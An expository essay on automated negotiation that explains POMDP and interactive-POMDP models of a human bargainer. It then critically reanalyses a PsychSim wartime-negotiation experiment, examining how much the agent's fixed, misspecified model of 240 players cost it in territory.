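# Modelling a human negotiator as an optimal POMDP planner: what a fixed and wrong model of the person costs

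## Bargaining as planning under partial information

Automated negotiation is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to bargain with each other or with people. Such a program may negotiate on its owner's behalf, advise someone who is new to bargaining, or act as a practice partner in training. A program that deals with a person has to predict which offers she will accept, what she will ask for, and when she will walk away. The part of the program that represents her beliefs and goals and uses them to predict her actions is called a *theory of mind*, a term from psychology. Pynadath, Wang and Marsella (2013), in *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, describe a common way to build one. The agent (the usual word for a program that chooses actions) models the person by applying its own reasoning to her beliefs, goals and capabilities instead of its own. An agent that plans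 optimally will therefore predict that she does too.

People often don't negotiate as optimal planners. Lin and Kraus point out in *Automated Negotiations* that people need not maximise their expected payoff, and that a dislike of unequal outcomes or a wish to return a favour may sway them. The optimal planner is therefore a doubtful model of a human negotiator, but how much does using it lower the agent's payoff? A model can mispredict a person without lowering the payoff at all, and can lower it considerably even when the person does exactly what the agent expected.

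### The bargaining table

In the simplest negotiation, two parties have one thing to divide. One party makes an offer, and the other accepts or refuses it. After a refusal, the proposer may try again or, under the protocol of *alternating offers*, the refuser makes an offer. If the talks fail, the status quo stays in place, one side opts out, or a court or an army settles the question. A party's *acceptance threshold*, the smallest offer she will accept, depends largely on what she can expect if the talks fail.

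Real negotiations usually involve more than one issue. *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations* (Johnson and Gratch, 2020) uses a job offer with four issues (salary, bonus, stock options and vacation) at ten levels each, which makes 10,000 possible contracts. An applicant who reaches no agreement within seven minutes gets only six points.

Under complete information, each side knows the state of the world and the other side's preferences. When information is incomplete, Lin and Kraus explain, one way to represent a negotiator's uncertainty is as a list of *types* the other party might be. Offers and refusals then give evidence about the other party's type. In Johnson and Gratch's example, a negotiator who keeps all the apples and offers the bananas probably likes bananas less than apples.

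Suppose two claimants dispute 100 acres of land. An agent represents one claimant, and a person represents the other. The agent may make her one offer. If she refuses it, a court awards all the land to one side. She wins with probability 0.4, and the case costs each side the equivalent of 5 acres. The agent must decide how many acres to offer.

### States, beliefs and policies

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a sequential decision problem in which the decision-maker sees only evidence about the state of the world, never the state itself. The standard account is that of Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, whose decision-maker is a robot in an office building where one corridor looks much like another. A POMDP has six parts:

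- a set of states S, which in a bargain would include the rounds left and hidden facts such as the other party's threshold;
- a set of actions A, such as offering, accepting and refusing;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a set of observations Ω, such as hearing "yes" or "no";
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′;
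- a reward function R(s, a), the immediate payoff that the decision-maker expects from action a in state s.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so that earlier history adds nothing.

Since the decision-maker cannot see the state, it keeps a *belief* b, a probability for every state. Why not simply act on the likeliest state? Because a robot that is lost should ask the way, and only a record of its own uncertainty will tell it that it is lost. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

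b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the transition function to the old belief. The factor O gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, illustrate this with the tiger game, which they take from Kaelbling and colleagues. A player faces two doors. Behind one is a prize worth 10, behind the other a tiger that costs 100. Listening costs 1, and the player hears the growl from the correct side 85 percent of the time. At the start each door has probability 0.5. After one growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is

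0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

Opening the right-hand door would now return 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so the player does better to listen again, for a reward of −1. A second growl from the left raises the probability that the right-hand door is safe to about 0.97 and the average return from opening it to about 6.7.

Such averages are *expected values*, and a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every belief. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which rewards count. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward over the horizon, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. (In bargaining γ has a natural reading: it is as if the talks might break off at every step with probability 1 − γ.) The value of a belief is then

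V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ],

the best available sum of reward now and value later. For a finite horizon one solves the last step first and works backwards. The horizon matters to what the player should do: with one step left, a growl is useless, since no later decision can draw on it.

An offer is often a way to gather information. A low offer that the other side will probably refuse uses up a round but can reveal something about her threshold for accepting. Asghar and Hoey (2015) refer to "information gathering" actions in *Monte-Carlo Planning for Socially Aligned Agents using Bayesian Affect Control Theory*, but the mathematics needs no separate category for them because the same calculation weighs what an offer may win and what it may reveal.

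All this assumes that the planner starts from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", a condition Kaelbling and colleagues state at the outset. An engineer can come close to such a model for a robot in a corridor, but this is harder in bargaining, where part of the dynamics is a person.

### A planner inside the planner

The crudest way to include the human negotiator in a POMDP is to treat her refusals and counteroffers as noise in the transition function, with fixed probabilities. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object that an agent built like this has no model of her to revise as the interaction goes on. Their *interactive POMDP* therefore makes models of the other party part of the state. Some of these models are simple, such as one in which she picks every action with equal probability. Others assume she has a POMDP of her own, made up of her beliefs, her actions and observations,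 the transitions she expects, her reward, and the criterion by which she adds up rewards over time.

To predict her moves with a model of that kind, the agent writes down her POMDP, computes her optimal policy, and puts that policy into its own transition function, so that on each of her turns it expects the action her policy gives. It then solves its own POMDP to find a *best response*, the policy that does best for the agent if she behaves as predicted.

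In the land dispute, both steps take only simple arithmetic. Going to court is worth 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35 acres to the person, so her optimal policy is to accept any offer of 35 or more (assuming she accepts when indifferent). An offer below 35 sends the parties to court, which is worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55 acres to the agent. An offer of exactly 35 leaves the agent with 65, so its best response is to offer 35.

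In the example, the person moves last, so she has no reason to think about the agent. In a longer negotiation, her planning problem includes the agent's, which includes hers, and so on. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) lists this nesting among the reasons that interactive POMDPs take a prohibitive amount of computation to solve, and designers limit it. Pynadath, Wang and Marsella (2013), in *Computational Models of Human Behavior in Wartime Negotiations*, note that one can limit both the agent's horizon and the depth to which it models others, and settle for an approximate best response. They built their agents on the simulation software PsychSim, an early version of which went further. In *PsychSim*, Marsella, Pynadath and Read deliberately gave each agent a false model of the others, in which the others hardly look ahead at all. This saved computing time, and they also thought it was closer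 to how people think about one another.

### What a linear reward implies

Solving the person's problem requires a guess at her reward, and the usual guess is linear. Johnson and Gratch call it a standard abstraction for studying and teaching negotiation. Each issue i has a weight wᵢ, each deal fixes a level lᵢ for it, and the deal is worth

u = Σᵢ wᵢ · lᵢ.

The modelled job applicant gets 5 points for each level of salary, 3 for bonus, 2 for stock and 1 for vacation, so one more level of salary is worth five levels of vacation, however much vacation she already has. Similarly, in a territorial dispute, the ninetieth acre is worth as much as the first. Anything outside the list of issues, such as how fair the split is or how courteously the other side behaved, is worth nothing unless the designer adds a quantity for it.

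A planner with a linear reward is also indifferent to risk. It considers only the average outcome, so it values 40 acres for certain the same as a 40 percent chance of 100. Many people would take the 40 acres, and many would settle for fewer. Suppose the person in the land dispute already owns 5 acres, enough to cover her court costs, and her satisfaction is the square root of the acres she ends up with. If she goes to court, she finishes with either 100 acres or none, so her expected satisfaction is 0.4 × √100 + 0.6 × √0 = 4. She would be equally satisfied with 16 acres for certain. Since she already owns 5, she will settle for as few as 11 of the disputed acres, while the linear model puts her threshold at 35.

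Designers still choose a linear reward because it needs only one number per issue, and each number has a plain meaning. Marsella and colleagues, who simulated school bullying, could turn a sadistic bully into an attention-seeking one by shifting weight from the victim's weakness to the onlookers' laughter. A linear reward also keeps planning simple, since it requires only averages. Differences in weights are enough to produce the situation that negotiation teachers care most about, in which each side gives up what it values less and both gain.

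### Five assumptions in one

"The person is an optimal planner" sounds like one assumption. It contains at least five, and a person can depart from any of them while keeping to the rest. In the land dispute each departure moves her threshold away from 35:

| The model assumes that | But suppose that she | Smallest offer she accepts | Her reply to an offer of 35 | What the agent loses by not knowing her threshold |
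|---|---|---|---|---|
| her objectives are land and costs | also values an agreement in itself, at 5 acres | 30 | accepts | 5 acres |
| she is indifferent to risk | has the square-root satisfaction described above | 11 | accepts | 24 acres |
| her beliefs about the world are right | puts her chance in court at 0.5 | 45 | refuses | nothing |
| her beliefs about the agent are right | expects a second offer of 50 | 50 | refuses | nothing |
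| her planning is flawless | forgets the cost of going to court | 40 | refuses | 5 acres |

The agent loses most with the person who dislikes risk, even though she accepts its offer of 35 acres just as it predicted. Only an offer that the agent had no reason to make would have exposed its error. The person who overrates her chances in court does not act as predicted, but the agent loses nothing by misjudging her. If it had known her threshold of 45 acres and offered that much, it would have kept 55, which is what going to court is worth to it anyway.

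The agent also cannot tell from her reply which assumption has failed. A refusal of 35 is equally consistent with three rows of the table, and an acceptance is consistent with the other two rows and with the optimal planner.

Designers can also adopt the weaker premise Lin and Kraus describe, that the other party may not maximise expected payoff but will prefer the better of two offers when she has both in front of her. Every person in the table satisfies this premise, but designers cannot infer a person's threshold from it.

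### One model or several

An agent with a *fixed model* assigns probability 1 to one model of the person and never revises it. An agent with a *distribution over models* assigns a probability to each of several models and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as the person acts. It can therefore weigh the chance that a model is wrong when it chooses an offer, which an agent with a fixed model never does. Suppose the agent with a distribution is unsure whether the person's threshold is 35 or 40 acres. Offering 40 is safe and leaves the agent with 60. Offering 35 leaves it with 65 if she accepts and 55, on average, if she doesn't, so 35 is the better offer only if the probability that her threshold is 35 is above one half.

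The update uses the probability of the person's action under each candidate. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's model, a rational planner chooses among its optimal actions with equal probability and never takes any other. A single refusal of 37 acres would therefore rule out the threshold of 35 permanently, even if the person had only misread the offer. If the designer instead allows for a mistake one time in ten, the same refusal lowers the probability of that threshold from 0.5 to 0.1.

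Both a fixed model and a distribution over models can be *misspecified*, meaning that the true process behind the person's behaviour is not among the models considered. A fixed optimal planner is misspecified if any of its five assumptions is false. A distribution is misspecified if every candidate is wrong in some respect, and Bayes' rule can then only move probability from one wrong model to another. If the person does something to which every candidate gives probability zero, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the new belief is undefined.

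Adding candidate models makes this less likely, but each one adds a planning problem to solve. With M candidates at each of l levels of nesting, the number of problems grows like M^l. Pynadath and colleagues doubt that the extra computation is worthwhile when greater accuracy does not raise the agent's own payoff, and they gave their wartime negotiator a single fixed model of the player.

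## The wartime negotiation agent and its fixed model of the player

The agent had to predict a person who was bargaining with it over disputed territory during a war. Pynadath and colleagues took the rules from two political science models that treat fighting as part of the bargaining. The two sides exchange offers, fight battles between offers, and stop when they agree on a split or when one side collapses and the other takes everything. Only one side knows the odds of battle, and the experimenters had the agent play that side.

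### Two games of war

Powell (2004), in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, treats war as a costly process in which the states risk military collapse as they fight. Much of the older theory instead treats a decision to go to war as a lottery that settles the matter at once, like going to court in the land dispute. In the version that people played, the player starts each round by proposing a share of the territory for the agent. The agent can accept, which ends the game, or refuse, or attack. If it refuses without attacking, the player decides whether to attack. The agent never makes an offer. In a battle, each side has a 10 percent chance of collapse, and a side that collapses alone loses all its territory. If neither side collapses, or both do, the next round begins with the same split of territory.

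*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models a war in which the two sides take turns making offers, and every refusal automatically leads to a battle. Each battle moves the *military position* one step along a scale. In the experiment, the scale ran from 0, where the player has lost the war, to 10, where she has won it. The player was the weaker side, starting at 3 with a 30 percent chance of winning each battle.

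Wang, Pynadath and Marsella (2013) report on the same experiment in *Subjective Perceptions in Wartime Negotiation*. Each side starts with 40,000 troops and loses 2,000 in each battle. If 15 rounds pass without an agreement or a military victory, both sides keep the territory they had at the beginning.

The player's screen showed her troops and territory, the number of rounds left, and the record of earlier offers and battles. It did not show the odds of battle, and she found out what she would lose by fighting only after she had fought. In the Slantchev game, she could at least watch the military position and count her wins and losses. In the Powell game, 82 percent of battles are indecisive, and she learned very little from those.

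Both models depend on her ignorance, because it makes the war last. Slantchev proves that if both sides know the odds, the side that moves first makes an offer that the other accepts at once, and nobody fights. A side that does not know the odds has a reason to open low and raise its offer after each refusal, since a weak opponent will settle for less than a strong one. Theorists call this *screening*, and the two sides fight while the uninformed one learns how strong its opponent is. In Slantchev's main case the opponent may be weak, middling or strong. Only the weak one accepts the first offer. The middling one makes a counteroffer that the uninformed side accepts. The strong one shows its strength by making a counteroffer sure to be refused, and gets an acceptable offer in the following round.

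Each person played each game twice, once starting with 28 percent of the territory and once with 72 percent. The number in each condition's name (Powell28, Powell72, Slantchev28 and Slantchev72) is the player's starting share, and the agent holds the rest. Pynadath and colleagues note that the two theorists had concentrated on an uninformed side that starts out satisfied, with the larger share. The experimenters added the conditions that start the player at 28 percent.

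### A planner with nothing to find out

The agent runs on PsychSim and chooses its actions by solving a POMDP. The state consists of the division of territory, the number of troops and, in the Slantchev game, the military position. The agent can accept or refuse offers in both games, attack in the Powell game, and make offers in the Slantchev game. Its transition function contains the true odds of battle. It observes the full state, so it doesn't use a POMDP's ability to handle hidden facts.

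The reward is linear. Each percent of territory counts for one point and the troops lost in a battle count for two, so a thousand troops are worth as much as 1 percent of the territory. The manual for Marsella and colleagues' software uses a similar war, between "Freedonia" and "Sylvania", as its running example, with one weight for troops and one for territory.

Pynadath and colleagues modelled the player with a copy of the agent's own POMDP, changing the reward to count her troops and territory instead of the agent's. The model treats her as knowing the odds and likely losses of every battle, which the experimenters hid from the real player. The agent plans its best response to the modelled player's optimal policy and does not revise its prediction in response to what the real player does during the game.

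The designers gave the agent only one model of the player because they could not know what odds of battle she had in mind, whether her desire for territory and troops was linear, what weights she gave them, or what she believed about the agent. An agent with a distribution over models needs a probability for each of these possibilities, and Pynadath and colleagues argue that it rarely has an accurate way to get one. They add that a richer theory of mind could make the agent do worse without a good account of the uncertainty. The single-model assumption also suited the experiment's first purpose, which was to compare people's behaviour with the broad predictions of game theory.

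The lack of good probabilities is a weaker reason for using a fixed model than it seems. The fixed model assigns probability 1 to the player knowing the odds of battle, although the designers made sure that no player knew them at the start. Even a crude mixture, with half the weight on a player who thinks battles are an even match, would have allowed for some ignorance. A fixed model does help in an experiment, because when a player departs from it, the experimenter can compare what the player did with exactly what the model predicted.

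Because the agent's model assumes that the player has complete information, the modelled player has no reason to screen. The model therefore leaves out the low opening offers and gradual increases that both theories predict for someone in the real player's position.

### When to attack

In the Powell game the agent has to know what it will do after a refusal before it can decide which offers to refuse. The agent wins the war in a single battle if the player collapses and it does not, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It loses the war with the same probability. The remaining 82 percent of the time the split stays as it was. For a side that holds T percent of the territory, one battle followed by peace is therefore worth

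0.09 × 100 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.82 × T − 2 = 7 + 0.82T.

A side with 28 percent of the territory gets 29.96 on average from attacking, about two points more than it has, so it should attack. A side with 72 percent gets 66.04, about six points less than it has, so it should not. Attacking and not attacking are equally good at 38.9 percent. An inconclusive battle leaves the territory unchanged, while a decisive one gives each side an even chance of taking all the territory or losing it all. That gamble is worth 50 on average, so it helps a side that holds little territory and hurts one that holds a lot.

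PsychSim's solution gives the same result. In Powell72, where the agent holds 28 percent, it attacks whenever it rejects an offer, and the player never makes that choice herself. In Powell28, where it holds 72 percent, it rejects offers without attacking. The modelled player makes the same calculation for her own side, so in Powell28 the agent expects her to attack after every refusal. This prediction depends entirely on a gain of 1.96 points, and real players attacked only 43 percent of the time.

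If the player is certain to attack after a refusal, the agent gains nothing by holding back. The same battle takes place with the same odds and losses whoever starts it, so attacking and refusing without attacking are both worth 66.04. Refusing without attacking is strictly better only if the player might leave the agent in peace. Pynadath and colleagues do not discuss this difficulty. In their other paper on the experiment, they describe the agent in this condition as "hoping to avoid a battle", but an agent that was sure of being attacked would have no such hope.

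### The two thresholds in the Powell game

In Powell72 the agent accepts any offer of at least 35 percent. One battle is worth only 29.96 to it, but if that battle is inconclusive it can fight another. To find the value of a longer war, one puts the value of the later battles in place of T and repeats the calculation:

V(n) = 7 + 0.82 × V(n − 1), starting from V(0) = 28.

Pynadath and colleagues give the threshold without this derivation, which is a reconstruction. The values for one to five rounds of fighting are 29.96, 31.57, 32.89, 33.97 and 34.85, so the five-round value almost exactly matches the published threshold of 35. Over the full 15 rounds the value would be 38.3, so an agent that looked to the end of the game would have held out for about three points more. The papers on the experiment do not specify how far ahead the agent looked.

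A horizon of two rounds also fits, as five rounds does, if one leaves out the cost of troops. Each round is then worth 9 + 0.82V, and two rounds give 35.2. The decisions about attacking are the same either way.

The threshold does not account for the possibility that the player will improve her offer. Suppose she offers 35 percent now and would offer 40 in the next round. Refusing and attacking is then worth 7 + 0.82 × 40 = 39.8 to the agent, nearly five points more than accepting. An agent that expected the player to screen it with rising offers would have some reason to wait. The fixed model assumes that the player knows from the start which offers the agent will accept, so the agent has no reason to expect her offers to rise.

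The threshold in Powell28 is harder to explain. The agent holds 72 percent and accepts any offer of 71 percent or more. If it expected an attack after each refusal, refusing would be worth 66.04 after one battle, so it should accept 67. If it expected the player to attack every round, waiting would be worth even less, about 51 after five rounds. An agent that expected no attack would compare each offer with the 72 percent it already holds and accept 72 or more. The published threshold is within a point of that figure and much further from the other two.

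Pynadath and colleagues do not explain the threshold of 71 percent. In describing the policy, they write that the agent weighs offers against its current 72 percent because it will not attack, and the player's attack plays no part in this account. In discussing the results, they write that the agent expected an attack and could have held out for more had it known that one might not come. These accounts conflict, because the agent could have held out for only one more point before reaching the status quo. The expected attack may never have entered the calculation of the threshold. If so, the agent's results in Powell28 are poor evidence of how much an agent loses by acting on a wrong prediction, because this agent did not act on its prediction.

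### Thresholds and offers in the Slantchev game

In the Slantchev game, nobody decides whether to attack, and the agent's threshold depends on the military position instead. A lower position means the agent is closer to winning the war, so it demands more. The table compares the published thresholds with those from a reconstruction that Pynadath and colleagues do not give. The reconstruction assumes that the agent looks exactly two battles ahead and ignores the troops it will lose.

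| Military position | Slantchev28: published threshold | Slantchev28: two battles ahead | Slantchev72: published threshold | Slantchev72: two battles ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 91.6 | 79 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 85 | 85.7 | 64 | 64.3 |
| 3 to 7 | 72 | 72.0 | 30 | 30.0 |
| 8 | 66 | 65.5 | 27 | 27.3 |
| 9 | 51 | 50.4 | 20 | 21.0 |

At position 1 in Slantchev28, for example, the agent wins the next battle, and with it the war, 70 percent of the time. Otherwise the marker moves to 2, where one more battle cannot end the war, and the agent expects to keep its 72 percent. Its expected share is therefore 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 72 = 91.6 percent. In Slantchev72 the calculation uses 30 instead of the agent's starting share of 28, because the agent keeps 30 if the player accepts its usual offer of 70. On these assumptions, all ten calculated figures are within one point of the published ones. Other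 software settings might fit equally well, but the match favours the two-round reading of the Powell72 threshold over the five-round one. It also suggests that the cost of troops, which is in the reward function, had little influence on the thresholds.

The threshold is flat from position 3 to position 7 because the agent's planning horizon is two battles. Two battles cannot finish the war from any of those positions, so the agent assigns no military advantage to its position, although it wins seven battles out of ten. The game starts at position 3. If the two sides never agreed, the agent would win the war within 15 battles about 92 percent of the time. Fighting on is worth about 80 points to it in Slantchev72, after subtracting the troops it would lose, but it accepts 30.

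That error comes from the agent's shortsightedness, not from its model of the player. The agent could bring about the long war by refusing her offers and proposing that she take nothing, and if she accepted, it would have the whole territory. Any assessment of how much the fixed model hurt the agent in this condition therefore has to account for the shortsightedness too, which may be the larger defect.

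The agent chooses its offers by running the calculation from the player's side. It assumes that she knows she will win only three battles in ten and will therefore settle for less than the agent would. In Slantchev28 it offers her 10 percent, and raises this to 30 percent at positions 8 and 9, where it is close to losing. In Slantchev72 it offers 70 percent, and cuts this to 20 percent at position 2 and 10 percent at position 1.

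The offer of 70 would suit a player as short-sighted as the agent. She holds 72 percent and will lose two points' worth of troops in the next battle without ending the war, so 70 now is as good as 72 afterwards. By the same reasoning, a player with 28 percent should want at least 26, so the offer of 10 would not suit her. A player who could foresee the whole war would take the 10, because the troops she stood to lose would outweigh any territory she could expect to keep. But in the other condition, the agent could have offered such a player far less than 70. Perhaps the agent did not need the player to accept the 10, because it already held 72 percent and would gain very little from any deal she would agree to.

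The agent never revises its estimate of her threshold, so her answers don't affect what it offers next. If she turns down 10 percent in Slantchev28, the agent repeats that offer on each of its turns until the military position passes 7.

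## How 240 players departed from the model, and what it cost the agent

Pynadath and colleagues recruited 240 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played all four conditions in random order. They took a survey before the first game and another after each game, and during play they answered questions about what the agent would do next. Sessions took 32 minutes on average. After discarding unfinished games, the experimenters had 955, with 238 in Powell72 and 239 in each of the other three conditions.

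### How often the model was right

For each decision, the experimenters checked whether the agent would have done the same in the player's position. The table gives the share of decisions that matched.

| Player's decision | Powell28 | Powell72 | Slantchev28 | Slantchev72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to offer | 84% | 59% | 21% | 34% |
| Whether to accept the agent's offer | – | – | 80.3% | 75.8% |
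| Whether to attack after a refusal | 43% | – | – | – |

The model's high score for predicting replies to offers, 80.3 percent, only reflects how often players refused. The model predicted a refusal every time because the agent, in the player's place, would have refused every offer it made. The model also predicted an attack every time, so it was right 43 percent of the time, the rate at which players attacked. Predicting that players would never attack would have been right more often.

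For replies, this test also differs from the forecast the agent used to plan its offers. In that forecast, the agent assumed the player would settle for less than the agent would, because she was losing the war. It may therefore have predicted some of the 145 acceptances that the table counts as errors.

The scores for offers depend on how wide a range of offers counted as a match. The agent makes no offers in the Powell games, so the experimenters worked out the range from its acceptance thresholds, since a side that insists on keeping 35 percent will not offer more than 65. Any offer from 0 to 65 percent therefore counted as a match in Powell28, and any offer from 0 to 28 percent in Powell72. Offers picked at random between 0 and 100 percent would match about 65 percent of the time in Powell28 and 28 percent in Powell72. The model scored 84 percent in Powell28 and 59 percent in Powell72,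 so it beat chance by more in Powell72.

In the Slantchev games, each of the agent's own offers is a specific figure, either 10 or 70 percent for most of the war, and Pynadath and colleagues do not specify how close a player's offer had to be to count as a match. Players' offers matched 77 percent of the time across the Powell games and 26 percent across the Slantchev games, but the targets differ so much that this is weak evidence that people were more predictable in one game than in the other.

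The targets also help explain the direction of the errors. In the Powell games, players could miss only by offering too much, and they did so in 16 percent of offers in Powell28 and 41 percent in Powell72. In Slantchev72, the offers that missed were also higher than the agent's on average. In Slantchev28, the great majority were lower, and Pynadath and colleagues write that they have no good explanation for this.

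One possible explanation is that the two groups had very different offers to match. If the experimenters compared each player with an agent in her own position, as they did in the Powell games, a player who started with 28 percent of the territory had to match an agent that usually offers 70 percent, and a player who started with 72 percent had to match one that usually offers 10. In their other paper on the experiment, Pynadath and colleagues report that, across both games, players who started with 28 percent offered 39 percent on average, and players who started with 72 percent offered 31. Those averages are far below 70 and well above 10, so the errors would run in opposite directions even if players had much the same attitude in both conditions.

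### How the two theories of war fared

The theories of Powell and Slantchev are built around the player's ignorance of the odds, which the fixed model leaves out. Pynadath and colleagues derived several predictions from these theories and tested them. The main one, screening, was supported, because players raised their offers from one round to the next more often than they repeated or lowered them. The evidence was weaker for whole games. In 352 games the player made only one offer. Of the other 603, 317 followed the screening pattern and 286 included a repeated or reduced offer.

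Some other predictions also held. Players offered less on average after winning a battle (31.7 percent) than after losing one (35.9 percent). The longer an agreement took, the less territory the player tended to get from it, although the correlation was weak (−0.20). The two sides settled in 60.8 percent of Slantchev games but 48.0 percent of Powell games. The experimenters had expected this difference because a single battle can end a Powell war. Settlements were also rarer when the player started with 28 percent of the territory (42.8 percent of games) than when she started with 72 percent (66.3 percent).

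The predictions about settlement speed and offer size failed. Agreements took an average of 3.13 rounds in the Powell games and 1.95 in the Slantchev games, although the experimenters expected the Powell games to settle faster because players have little to learn by fighting on. The average offer was slightly higher in the Powell games, at 36.3 percent against 33.3 percent. The experimenters had expected it to be lower because players in those games see less evidence of their own weakness.

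The failed prediction about speed counts more against the experimenters' reading of the theory than against the theory. Slantchev argues that information comes out quickly in his model because a side that refuses an offer has to make one of its own. That is a reason to expect faster settlements in his game, and they were faster.

Slantchev had already published a correction in 2006 showing that his exact timetable, in which a middling opponent settles one round before a strong one, does not hold. The proof had overlooked that an acceptable counteroffer would reveal to the uninformed side that its opponent was not strong. The uninformed side would then demand more, so a patient middling opponent may do better to act like a strong one. In that case, both types of opponent make offers that are sure to be rejected and wait for the uninformed side's next offer. The uninformed side still screens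 in the corrected analysis, so the prediction that did best in the experiment does not depend on the faulty proof.

Slantchev also expects total military victory to be rare. Yet 39 percent of the games based on his model ended without a settlement, and very few unsettled wars last the full 15 rounds. This is partly because the agent repeated its offers regardless of the player's answers, so players did not face the kind of opponent the theory describes.

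### Deals that the model ruled out

In Powell28 the modelled player offers at most 65 percent, and the agent accepts nothing below 71. In Powell72 the figures are 28 and 35. If real players had behaved like the modelled one, no Powell game could have ended in an agreement, but 229 of the 477 did. Pynadath and colleagues report these thresholds but do not point out that they rule out agreement with the modelled player.

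The settlement rate of 48 percent covers both Powell conditions together, but other figures show that the agreements did not all come from one of them. In 49 of the Powell28 games there was no battle, and the agent finished those games with 76.5 percent of the territory on average. Without a battle or a deal, it would have kept exactly 72 percent. Since a deal could add at most 28 points, at least eight of these games must have ended in deals.

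Wang and colleagues report that the agent attacked first in 35 percent of all Powell games, or about 167 games. These were all Powell72 games, because the agent attacks only in that condition, where it does so whenever it refuses an offer. It must therefore have accepted the player's first offer in the other 71 or so Powell72 games.

The agent gained from these errors because its reply depends on the offer it receives, not the one it predicted. When a player in Powell72 offered 45 percent, the agent accepted it, even though the model allowed only offers of 28 percent or less.

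The model's predictions are oddly pessimistic, even under its own assumptions. Both sides lose troops in a battle, so if they know the odds, they should always be able to find a split they both prefer to fighting. The thresholds leave no such split because the agent with 72 percent holds out for 71, as if refusing carried no risk of an attack.

### What the departures did to the agent's share

Pynadath and colleagues judge the agent by the territory it held at the end. They do not give its average for each condition, but the averages they and Wang and colleagues give for other groupings of the games determine these figures to within about a point:

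| Condition | Agent's share at the start | Agent's average share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Powell28 | 72% | 62% |
| Powell72 | 28% | 47% |
| Slantchev28 | 72% | 94% |
| Slantchev72 | 28% | 62% |

The agent gained territory in every condition except Powell28, where players could decide whether to attack. Although they attacked after only 43 percent of refusals, they had so many chances that they started a war in 190 of the 239 games. The agent finished those games with 57.7 percent of the territory on average, compared with 76.5 percent in the 49 peaceful ones. Pynadath and colleagues conclude that the model correctly identified what was best for players, and that the agent benefited when they did something else.

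The direction of that effect is clear, since peace alone would have left the agent with its original 72 percent. But players who chose not to attack account for only part of the 18.8-point gap. The last 4.5 points, from 72 to 76.5, can only have come from generous offers. Some of the players who made those offers may never have had to decide whether to attack, because the agent accepted at once.

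The agent may also have lost value in the same condition by refusing offers better than its average result. It refused an offer of 65 percent, which the model allowed the player to make, although it averaged only 62 percent. It would have accepted if it had acted on its own prediction that a refusal meant war. How much it lost depends on how many players offered between 62 and 70 percent and what they did after a refusal, neither of which the papers report.

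The evidence on offers is harder to interpret because the correlation changed sign with how the game ended. In the 375 games that ended with the agent accepting an offer, players whose offers more often matched the model finished with less territory (a correlation of −0.32), so the agent finished with more. In the other 580 games, such players finished with more territory (0.34). Pynadath and colleagues attribute the first result to the benefit of an accurate model. They take the second as a sign that the agent should have lowered its acceptance threshold for players who made low offers, instead of leaving the outcome to the battlefield or the status quo.

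Neither correlation isolates the effect of accuracy, because both pool all four conditions. As explained above, an offer that the agent accepted in a Powell game never matched the model. A player whose first offer was accepted therefore scored zero, while one who made several low offers before giving in scored high. The score thus partly measures how long a player held out. It also varies with the condition. Quick acceptances were common in Powell72, where a player could keep up to 65 percent of the territory, while a deal in Powell28 left her with at most 29 percent. These differences alone could produce the negative correlation.

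A similar problem affects the 580 games in which the agent accepted no offer. Players' offers matched the model far more often in the Powell games, where battles were even, than in the Slantchev games, where the agent won seven battles in ten. Players with high scores may have kept more territory because more of them were playing the fairer game. The advice to lower the threshold may suit Powell28, but in Slantchev72 the agent already accepted 30 percent when it could expect far more from fighting on.

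The study's clearest sign of harm is that, across all the Slantchev games, the agent won less territory the more a player's actions departed from the model (a correlation of −0.46). In the Powell games the correlation was close to zero. The length of the war may again explain the Slantchev result. Every refusal counts as a match with the model, so a player who refuses round after round looks predictable while the stronger side wears her down. A player who makes an acceptable offer early departs from the model and ends the war before the agent can win it. The agent then loses territory because it accepts too little, and a better forecast of her offer would not have changed its reply.

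Acceptances seemed to make little difference to the agent's result. The agent finished with an average of 22.2 percent of the territory in the 145 Slantchev games that ended with the player accepting its offer, and 22.5 percent in the other 333. Pynadath and colleagues conclude that this kind of error had little effect on the outcome.

The averages again combine two different situations. In Slantchev28, where 91 of the acceptances took place, a player who accepted the usual offer of 10 percent left the agent with 90, 18 points more than it started with. In Slantchev72, a player who accepted the usual offer of 70 left it with only 30, although fighting on was worth about 80 points to it after the cost of troops. For the average accepted offer across both games to be as low as 22.2 percent, no more than 29 of the 54 players who accepted in Slantchev72 can have taken 70. The others accepted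 10 or 20 percent when they had almost lost the war. Acceptances could therefore have helped the agent considerably in some games and hurt it in others, with little change in the overall average.

### The missing comparison

Pynadath and colleagues conclude that the agent did well, though not perfectly, because most of the players' departures from its model did not hurt its results. Their analysis compares players who all faced the same agent, so it can show whether the agent does better against people who fit its model. To learn whether the agent would do better with a different model, they would have needed to test a second agent that used one.

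The risk-averse person in the land dispute shows why the two questions can have different answers. She would have settled for 11 acres, but an analysis like this one would count her acceptance of 35 as a match and find no error. The wartime agent could also have conceded more territory than it needed to in Slantchev28, where it raised its offer from 10 to 30 percent when it was close to losing. Any player who accepted 30 percent might have taken less, and the record of her decisions would not show it.

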